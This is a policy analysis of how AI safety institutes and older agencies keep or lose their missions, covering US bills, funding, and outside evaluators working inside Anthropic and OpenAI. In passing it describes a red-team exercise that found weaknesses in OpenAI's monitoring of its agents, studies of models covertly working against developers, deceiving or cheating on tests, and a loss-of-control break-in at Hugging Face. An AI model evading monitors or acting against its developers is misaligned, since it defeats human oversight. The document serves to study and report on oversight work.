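Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in 2022, in response to the government's mistakes during Covid-19. Its job was to coordinate the many departments that deal with outbreaks. When the White House opened it, officials called it "a permanent office" in the Executive Office of the President.

Accounts of the White House pandemic office's size vary. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, while Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, by a former leader of the office, says it had more than 20 experts. Either figure is small for an office that led the domestic response to bird flu, mpox and Marburg virus, mapped government spending on vaccines and treatments, and wrote a playbook for future outbreaks.

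Time counted 18 staff in the office in January 2025, 14 of them career officials on temporary assignment. More than half the staff were leaving by Inauguration Day, as political appointees made way for successors and several career officials returned to their own agencies. Goodman reported in *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness* that the new administration had not filled the office, which until then had held regular interagency meetings on bird flu. Six people remained after the handover, and the last of them left by the end of June.

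It is unclear whether the office had a director in those months. NOTUS describes Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, as the administration's choice to lead it. Think Global Health says the appointment never took effect and that Parker worked for the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. He resigned in July 2025, after which both teams were empty.

Congress had not repealed the act or voted to cut the office's funding. The president could empty the office without asking Congress to do either, by not replacing people who left. This is much easier with a unit in his own executive office that relies on borrowed staff.

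A year later the administration partly reversed course. In early July 2026 it appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official on loan from the health department, to lead the office. It also put Rachel Idowu, an experienced epidemiologist, in charge of biological response at the National Security Council. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office alone. That month American Oversight (2026), a group that uses public records laws to investigate the government, requested documents on whether the White House was prepared for a pandemic.

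KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director on 10 November. Twenty days later the administration made her acting head of the FDA, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The story does not mention the pandemic office, so she may have kept that post. If she did, the only known official at an office that Congress created to coordinate the whole government would also be running one of the country's largest health regulators.

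The White House's defence is that three of its policy councils now share the work. This could work in principle, because coordination depends more on people with authority than on an office with a particular name. But one important task is long overdue. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later, the White House science office had not released them. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving. Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, is also one of the two advisers who were reportedly due to oversee senior officials of the US AI centre.

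The playbook went to the National Security Council. One former official believed that the current staff had consulted it but did not know how closely they were following it. Nobody can say how much a fully staffed office would have improved the response to the year's measles and Ebola outbreaks. Most of the critics once worked in the office or close to it, so they are likely to value its work highly. The missed deadlines are stronger evidence because anybody can check them.

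### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board investigates the root causes of explosions, leaks and other chemical accidents and recommends how to prevent similar ones. It cannot fine companies or force them to change anything. In this respect it resembles the AI institutes more closely than a regulator such as the NRC does.

Congress authorized the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, but the board did not start work until 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*. It now costs about $14 million a year, more than the $10 million that Congress gives the US AI centre.

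Trump has asked Congress to end the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in every budget he has proposed since 2017. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) explains that he can't abolish the board himself because a statute established it, so he asks lawmakers to give it no money. For fiscal year 2026, the board itself requested zero dollars from the White House, according to The Spokesman-Review. An executive agency normally has to follow the president's budget, even when that budget would close it.

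Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025) quotes one of the administration's two reasons, that the board duplicates the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency, OSHA. But those agencies write and enforce the rules, and an investigation may find that the rules were inadequate. An agency has some reason to overlook faults in its own work, so a separate investigator is useful even if the technical skills overlap.

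The second complaint, reported by the law firm Fisher Phillips, was that the board recommends policies it has no authority to enforce. This is an odd objection, because Congress designed the board to make recommendations. Both regulators have used those recommendations in their rules, so the board has influence without legal power, but that influence depends on others choosing to act.

Fisher Phillips thought the board was unlikely to survive, since Republicans controlled both chambers, but Congress kept funding it. The House proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and in January 2026 they agreed on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The House passed the bill 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Those margins are weak evidence of support for the board, because the same bill funded several large departments,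 including Commerce, the AI centre's parent department, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). Both chambers had put money for the board in their own drafts, which is stronger evidence.

Trump signed the bill, then again proposed no funding for the board for 2027. On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank failed at a packaging plant in Longview, Washington, and the board investigated. OPB (2026) reported that the area's representative, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, urged the administration to fund the investigators. In June, The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* described the same contradiction in West Virginia, where the administration was trying to close a board that was still investigating accidents. The January appropriation ran only to 30 September, so the board needed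 Congress to reject the president's proposal again.

The board and the OTA both cost little and had no power to enforce anything, and opponents accused both of duplication. But the OTA's opponents controlled Congress, which decides on funding, while the board's main opponent was a president, who can only propose a budget. The board's work is also easier for a politician to defend. After an explosion, a member of Congress has constituents who want to know why it happened, whereas few voters in 1995 could have named an OTA report that affected them.

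### How often governments end agencies

These four agencies were chosen because they were abolished, emptied or split, so they can't show how likely an agency is to be abolished. The selection also leaves out the kind of change that matters most for mission drift, in which an agency keeps its name and budget but slowly takes on different work. Such cases seldom become well known because the agency has no closing date. All four agencies also had a statute, so they can't show how much worse they would have fared without one, which limits what they imply for writing the AI institutes into law.

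Larger counts avoid some of these problems. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman checked whether 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. He found that 148 of them, or 85%, did. This supported the common belief that government agencies rarely disappear.

David Lewis, another political scientist, came to a very different conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which found that 62% of the American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period.

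The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kaufman started with organisations that already existed in 1923, many of them old, so they had survived the years when agencies are most likely to be closed. He would also have missed any agency created and closed between his two dates. Lewis counted agencies from their creation, so his figure is the better guide for AI institutes, which are all new.

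The 62% figure still can't be used as each institute's chance of closing, because it combines agencies that Lewis's data tracked for very different lengths of time. An agency founded in 1950 had 47 years in which to close before the data ended, while one founded in 1995 had two. Some of the surviving agencies must have closed later. Such counts also depend on what a researcher treats as a termination. The AEC, for example, ceased to exist in 1975, but other agencies continued nearly all its work.

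Lewis argued that agencies are most at risk after political turnover, when people who opposed them gain power. The OTA fits this well, since it closed within about a year after control of Congress changed. So does the pandemic office, which lost most of its staff as one president replaced another.

In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis found that agencies lasted longer if their founders had insulated them from the president. Founders could do this by placing an agency outside the cabinet departments and the president's own office, or by giving it a board whose members serve fixed terms. His finding fits the contrast between the Chemical Safety Board, which is independent and has such a board, and the pandemic office, which had neither protection.

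An agency's design might add little to its chances of survival. Lawmakers may give the best protection to agencies that already have strong support, and that support could explain why they last. Protection from one branch of government also does not help against another. No president could dismiss the OTA's director or reassign its staff, but the OTA closed because it had no such protection from Congress, its own patron.

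### What carries over to AI testing bodies

The US AI centre costs about as little as the OTA and the Chemical Safety Board did, so closing it would save almost nothing. Its survival will probably depend more on whether someone with influence over the budget wants to keep it than on whether it is worth the money. British ministers have shown that they want to keep their institute for now by giving it another £120 million.

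The American centre is particularly vulnerable to the charge of duplication. The OTA's critics could point to other bodies that might do its work. An official who wanted to close the centre could do the same, because Trump's June 2026 order put other agencies in charge of cyber testing, even though the overlap covers only cyber and the administration itself created it.

The AEC's history is relevant to Britain and the EU. The British government put the same ministers in charge of AI testing and dealings with AI companies. The AEC's commissioners had a similar arrangement in 1961, when they kept a separate regulatory staff but remained in charge of both regulating and promoting nuclear power. Such an arrangement can protect testers from day-to-day pressure, but it does little when a minister has to choose between acting on a worrying test result and securing investment from the company involved.

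A long gap in AI testing would probably do more harm than the gap in technology assessment did. Congress went about six years without a replacement for the OTA, but much of what it needed to know about energy or transport changed far more slowly than AI models do. A testing team that stopped for even one year would return to models quite unlike those it had learned to test, and many of its specialists would have taken other jobs, quite possibly at AI companies.

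The comparison with AI safety institutes fails on access to information and products. The NRC can refuse a licence to a reactor whose owner withholds information. The Chemical Safety Board has the legal power to enter a plant and subpoena records. The OTA could require information from executive agencies, and it did not need companies to lend it products because its statute barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. The pandemic office mostly coordinated departments that already answer to the president.

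The British and American AI institutes, by contrast, can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. An institute could therefore keep its legal basis, budget and staff and still have nothing important to test, which could not have happened to any of the four older bodies. Britain came close to this in September 2026, when the White House interrupted its early access to models. A politician who wants to weaken a testing body may find it easier to press developers to withhold their models than to get the body abolished.

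The OTA had no industry behind it, but the American centre has some industry support. OpenAI has called for a stronger centre, and Brad Carson gave industry some of the credit for its survival in 2025. That support may protect the centre's budget better than a sympathetic committee chairman could. But the centre cannot delay the companies' products, and they might not defend a tester that could. The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers, so it needs their goodwill less but also has less reason to expect it.

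## Would a statute have kept the institutes to their mission?

Congress created all four of those older agencies by statute, but the US AI centre has never had one. The Commerce Department set it up by its own decision in 2023, and a commerce secretary could close it the same way. A simple explanation for its troubles may be that, without a statute, a new official can also rename, redirect or silence it by announcement.

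The events of 2025 and 2026 fit that hypothesis. No law listed the centre's duties, so Howard Lutnick could rewrite its mission in a press statement. No law protected its director either, so the White House could remove Collin Burns after four days. Officials could halt the centre's reports with an instruction because it had no duty to publish. It also had no right of access to models, so it needed the developer's consent for every test of an unreleased one.

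But a gap in the law may have allowed the shift without causing it. A better test is to compare the clauses of the bills now before Congress with what happened.

### Three proposals for one small centre

The oldest is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Its sponsors, led by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young, first introduced it in 2024. A committee approved it that year, but the sponsors failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). This was a serious setback because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has passed as part of the defence bill, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

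The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the body again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, a week after Obernolte introduced it, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

With the Democrat Lori Trahan, Obernolte also wrote a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft includes text from the Senate bill. The draft also adds duties for the companies.

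| | Senate bill | House bill | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST | NIST, with an optional study of a move | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Money authorized | No sum in the section on the centre | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Director | No rule on appointment or removal | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term | Commerce secretary appoints, no fixed term |
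| Publication of test results | Optional | Optional | Optional, but summaries of audits compulsory |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary for the centre, compulsory for licensed auditors |
| Expiry of the centre's legal basis | None | After five years | After three years |

The House column describes the bill as Obernolte introduced it. The House Science Committee then made technical changes and added work on standards for AI agents, on interpretability, and on AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

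### What the bills would have changed

None of the bills would have kept Burns in his job. The House bill requires a director with suitable experience, which he probably had, but it sets no term of office and no grounds for dismissal. Congress could add a clause that limits dismissal to misconduct or neglect, but courts might strike it down, as the Supreme Court did in 2020 with similar protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

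The June 2026 halt on reports would also have been lawful under all three. The House bill lets the director publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", but a director whom the secretary can dismiss is unlikely to defy an order not to publish. The bill does require the secretary to report to two congressional committees every year, including on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. Congress would have learned something, but possibly many months late and in general terms.

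One clause could make it harder for the centre to start publishing findings about American models. The House bill and the draft both bar the centre from publishing information that a company has provided unless the company consents. A lawyer could argue that this covers results from testing an unreleased model. The centre needs no such consent to test a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the law could entrench the present imbalance, in which the public learns more about Chinese models than American ones. The Senate bill is stricter and allows only the company and the centre to have access to the company's confidential material. Read literally, this could stop the centre from showing such material to the intelligence agencies.

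The draft does better because it would also require developers to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk before or when they deploy a new frontier model, along with the results and the extent of any outside testing. That duty would remain even if officials told the centre to stop writing reports.

The House bill would require the director to evaluate frontier systems from both the United States and foreign adversaries, so no secretary could confine the centre to Chinese models. But Lutnick never tried to, and most of what he ordered in 2025 would have been legal under this bill. The Senate bill and the draft would constrain a secretary even less because they give the centre so many tasks, 17 and 27 respectively. Both include a list of occupations that need more training. If the centre lacked the money for every task, it would have to choose, and the law would not require it to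 prioritise severe risks.

The House bill and the draft would have helped most by giving the centre more influence. Both give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June the centre had only a minor part in the decision to block Anthropic's models. The director would not have outweighed the Treasury secretary or the chief of staff, but a place in the process would have made the centre's test results harder to ignore.

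A statute would probably also have saved the centre's name, though the name mattered least of everything it lost. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that when the department told its staff in October 2026 to write "super intelligence" in emails, speeches and official titles, it left legal language unchanged.

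### Auditors with a right of access

The draft's main innovation is a system of private auditors. It would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Within a year of the law's passage, each would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the centre, and audits would follow every six months.

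The developer must give the auditor timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the auditor has seven days to tell the centre, and the developer has another seven to respond.

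The draft's definition of catastrophic risk is close to what the founders of the institutes had in mind. It covers foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model must cause the harm by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers would have 15 days to report a loss of control to the centre. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

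However, Transformer points out that a developer could ignore an auditor's recommendations. The centre could refer breaches of the law to the Attorney General, who serves the president. It would also license the auditors, so a White House that controlled the centre could influence them too. Audits would begin a year after enactment and the centre's legal basis would expire after three years, so the system might run for only two years before Congress had to renew it.

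### Permission to spend is not money

The sums in the bills authorize later spending but don't provide the money, so the centre would still need an appropriation each year. It received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The House bill's $20 million would double that, but the think tank IFP estimated that even a limited version of the centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan would cost $26 million. Obernolte himself called the figure in the bill "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right number. Transformer's sources gave a different reason, a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million.

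The shortage is odd because many of the people involved say they want to end it. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, told the committee that funding should perhaps exceed even what the proposed amendments would provide. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more resources to recruit experts who would earn more in industry. Yet the bill still lets the centre hire no more than 15 specialists outside normal pay rules, and Obernolte withdrew his amendment on that cap too.

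Cybersecurity Dive calculated that the draft would authorize $300 million over three years. At $100 million a year, the centre would have slightly more than the British institute's June 2026 budget of about $88 million. It could also charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors and spend the proceeds without a further appropriation. This is the only clause in the three proposals that would protect the centre if Congress stopped its appropriation, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Part of the centre's income would depend on the industry, but the law would require companies to pay even after a bad result.

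### After the November elections

In August 2026 the bill-tracking site Modern Action listed the House bill as awaiting action with no vote scheduled and the Senate bill as still in committee.

The draft was less likely to pass, because it would override many state laws on AI. Republican Chip Roy called that a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Most Democrats disliked it too, and some Republicans objected to the new regulation. The strongest provisions for governing catastrophic risk are therefore in the proposal with the least chance of becoming law. Its sponsors have since tried to advance parts of it separately.

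July's incidents gave lawmakers of both parties a new reason to act. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that these lawmakers were floating proposals amid fears that developers could lose control of their models. Democrats then won both chambers. Their win probably improves the prospects for more money, since Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had supported $100 million and Cantwell co-sponsors the Senate bill. It also makes a broad override of state laws less likely.

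Any of the three bills that has not become law when a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again. Trump could also veto any bill the new majority passed.

### Britain's promise of a law

The British institute was supposed to get a statute. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said a bill the following year would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. He renamed the institute in a speech three months later.

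The institute still had no statute at the end of November 2026, and the legislation that Andy Burnham had just promised concerned cyber security.

The arm's-length status Kyle promised would have addressed the institute's clearest conflict of interest by separating its testers from officials who court Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. The binding agreements he promised would have mattered more in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from Britain, because ministers could have invoked a legal duty. The companies might still have withheld the models, since they would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government.

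### Bodies with and without a statute

Legal status alone does not determine whether a body keeps its capacity. Britain and America both created their institutes by announcement, without a statute. America's has suffered, but Britain's has gained staff and money and still works on loss of control. South Korea wrote its institute into law, but it had only six technical evaluators in September 2026. Congress gave the White House pandemic office a statute, and the White House still let it empty.

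A statute might still help the American centre. A British government normally has a majority in Parliament and can change a law that gets in its way. An American president needs Congress to do so, and Congress may refuse, as it did when Trump tried to close the Chemical Safety Board. A statute therefore protects an agency from the executive better in the United States than in Britain, and Britain's success without one is weak evidence about whether the American centre needs one.

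The content of the law also matters. South Korea's law and the House bill mainly create an office. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers, and the 2026 amendments left the duties on systemic risk unchanged. On this evidence, a law that imposes duties on developers protects work on catastrophic risk better than one that only establishes a testing body.

### Other explanations

Limited funding explains the American centre's small size better than its legal status does. Congress gave it the same sum under two presidents, so the shortage began before Lutnick changed its mission. But limited funding can't explain why the centre stopped publishing reports, because it was still doing the evaluations and publishing them would have cost little.

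Some lawmakers blame the centre's host, the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote growth, which may conflict with finding that a product is dangerous. Transformer reports that members have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department. I doubt this would solve much, because Britain's institute kept its programme through years in a department that wanted AI investment just as badly. The Energy Department also has its own supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

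Political demand is a stronger rival explanation. British prime ministers wanted the institute and paid for it. In Washington, senior officials took a close interest only after Mythos appeared, and they did more to control the centre's results than to strengthen the centre. Demand may still help the centre. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening incident could suddenly create a lot of interest in "beefing up" the centre. At the July hearing, Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face as proof that the centre was urgently needed, but there had been no vote by August.

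A better-protected centre would still depend on the companies, because neither the House bill nor the Senate bill would require anyone to hand over an unreleased model.

Politics explains why the White House wanted to silence and redirect the centre, and the lack of a statute best explains how easily it could. A law like the House bill would have made this somewhat harder and more visible to Congress, but would not have prevented it.

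### The risk of making drift permanent

A law passed now might also preserve what the centre has become. The Senate bill defines its mission as helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. That is narrower than both the founding aim of leading the government's work on AI safety and what the centre does today. The bill puts the priority tests for weapons and autonomous cyber-attacks in a separate programme that NIST would run with the Energy Department. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, the sponsors present the whole act as a way to keep American leadership in a global race.

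The House bill is less open to this objection. The first activity it lists is measuring risks, and it lets the centre's director take any other action needed for the centre's work. Committee members easily added research on autonomous AI development, which bears directly on loss of control. The five-year expiry would also force Congress to revisit the mission. If Congress let the law lapse, a secretary could presumably keep the centre going by executive decision, as now.

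The most harmful clause in both the House bill and the draft has little to do with the centre's mission. It would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information a company gives the centre to regulate the related activity. If a developer's own data showed that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, the centre could warn other officials, but a regulator could not rely on that data to restrict the model. The best argument for the clause is that companies might share less without it. But nobody has to act on the centre's warnings even now, and the clause would forbid regulators, who are among those best placed to act, from using the data to do so. A later commerce secretary could quickly reverse Lutnick's instructions, but removing this clause early would take another act of Congress.

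## How independent AI safety organisations have responded

The draft law before Congress would require large developers to hire private auditors, but several independent evaluators already work inside the companies without such a requirement. These organisations are independent of government and the AI companies, and they test models or audit safety measures. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has tried most of the strategies open to such groups. It helps governments, briefs legislators and examines companies from within, so its experience helps show what an evaluator gains and loses when a government institute changes course.

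### Staying close to governments

METR has kept its ties with government bodies as their names have changed. Its home page says that it partners with the UK AI Security Institute, belongs to NIST's consortium and California's Cybersecurity Task Force, and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. In a June progress report, METR (2026) says that at least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's free software for running large numbers of tests.

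An evaluator that works with an institute can get its results to ministers. Apollo Research did this in 2023, when the UK institute published Apollo's experiment with a simulated trading firm among its own early findings. But the institute decides what happens to the work. A partner in the US centre's classified testing, for example, might discover something important and never be able to discuss it.

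This strategy fails when the partnership formally continues but produces nothing, which is hard for outsiders to see. METR still lists the NIST consortium under its old "AI Safety Institute" name, and NIST had to "restart" its partners' group on chemical and biological security in 2026.

Evaluators can also work in places with binding rules. In Europe the Code of Practice often requires outside evaluations, and the AI Office can order a developer to act on a bad result. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh expect laws in California, New York and Connecticut, along with the EU's AI Act, to make evaluation central to governing frontier AI (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

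However, work for a regulator may be as confidential as work for an intelligence agency, and it can conflict with work inside the companies. The Commission has to consider its outside testers' recent contracts with AI developers, and METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR would have to persuade the Commission that unpaid work doesn't compromise its independence, and it might succeed. The strategy will have failed if the AI Office takes expert advice for years without ever ordering a change to a model, or if Congress overrides the state laws before anyone enforces them.

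### Security language and lobbying

An evaluator can also describe loss of control as a security problem. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

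The underlying worry is that a model might act against its developer without anyone noticing. Security officials will recognise the exercise because it resembles a test of defences against a disloyal employee. It also gives engineers a list of faults to fix. The British institute's work on loss of control continued under the label "security", so the approach can work inside government too.

But some concerns about loss of control, such as whether a company should slow down, don't involve a specific vulnerability that can be fixed. Security findings are also easy to classify. A group that adopts the language of security should worry if its cyber work keeps growing while its work on loss of control shrinks, because that would be mission drift in a private organisation.

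Others have tried to improve the institute itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted the new names in both countries and pressed Congress to give the American centre more money and authority. METR also met the House Science Committee on 15 September 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

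A campaign like this could win duties that a future commerce secretary cannot cancel. Its supporters may have to accept bad clauses in return, such as the one that would stop regulators from using a company's data against it. The clearest sign of failure would be a law that creates an office with little money and no power over developers. The campaign for funding has had little success, since Congress has not yet raised the centre's yearly grant.

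### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Later that month the White House accord also called for an external auditor or evaluator. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

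Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment, with access similar to that of the company's risk assessors. METR can make its conclusions public, and by Anthropic's account the company has no veto over them. It can still insist on removing material that falls into categories fixed beforehand, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides which material belongs in them. METR is allowed to tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

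Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is too favourable, because a bank, unlike an AI company in this arrangement, cannot remove its examiners.

METR published the first results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for loss of control because a company whose models build their successors may have less time to notice a fault. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company since 12 August, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

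METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on an index combining many test scores, which had been climbing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

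Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a faster way to train models could increase the risk. But that reason also suits the company's commercial interests, and Anthropic alone decides when it applies.

Deeper access seems to have made secrecy a bigger problem. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for a pilot. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. By autumn, METR could see far more at Anthropic, but much of it was too sensitive to publish.

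Anthropic also controlled what METR could look into. Partway through, it dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. The dropped check worries me more than the redactions, because METR saw the redacted evidence and could take it into account, whereas nobody outside Anthropic has checked this split.

METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An earlier review seems to have led to changes. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of an Anthropic risk report alongside an updated one, and said it expected the company to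 revise the public report accordingly.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Scale | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments and the pace of AI research | Six staff | Its own results, with redactions that Anthropic can require |
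| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months | Two reports, with redactions that OpenAI may request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | One training run, then a second test of the monitors | Under OpenAI's general terms |
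| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | A team of interpretability researchers | Lessons as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* let the company seek redactions of confidential information and delays in publication. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods.

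Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before it came out. Apollo pointed out that a dangerous model might do harm inside the company long before release, and that no test of the finished model could have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the risk also lies in the company's procedures, which a tester can't see by questioning a model.

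In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine training records, test results and logs of how OpenAI's staff use the models. It wants to know whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. The paper treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work as an essential part of the agreement.

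One condition is that Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it, for example that their team skipped a safety test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

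Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

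The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these conditions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and loss of control may first appear in a model the public has never heard of. However, the board committee will receive the complete findings and can press the company to act.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, concludes that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, though he is glad that credible partners are doing valuable work that OpenAI did not have to allow. He thinks the part played by Goodfire, an interpretability company, looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator is not in a good position to criticise a company that could one day own it.

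OpenAI's terms on redactions may be better than Anthropic's. OpenAI can "request" redactions from Apollo and Transluce, and Transluce can appeal to the board committee, whereas Anthropic can insist on redactions and decides for itself whether they are justified. A lot depends on whether OpenAI lets evaluators refuse its requests, which won't be known until the first reports appear.

### What a government tester gets

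In 2025, private and government testers did fairly similar work for OpenAI. The company said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had worked with the British and American institutes and with METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. It also said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

Evaluators now working inside the companies can see more of how a model was developed than the institutes can. The institutes' published agreements concern access to models before and after release, but don't mention training records or interviews with engineers, both of which Apollo will have. The institutes are better placed to test for weapons risks, because they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge. All four OpenAI pilots concern alignment and monitoring, so they can't replace government tests on biological and chemical weapons.

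Government testers can also tell ministers what they found without asking a company to approve the wording. METR has published a disagreement with a leading American developer about that developer's models, while the US centre has published no report devoted to an American model. The British institute also publishes findings on named models, but American officials interrupted its access in September, and METR has no protection against such an interruption either.

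### A clearinghouse for auditors

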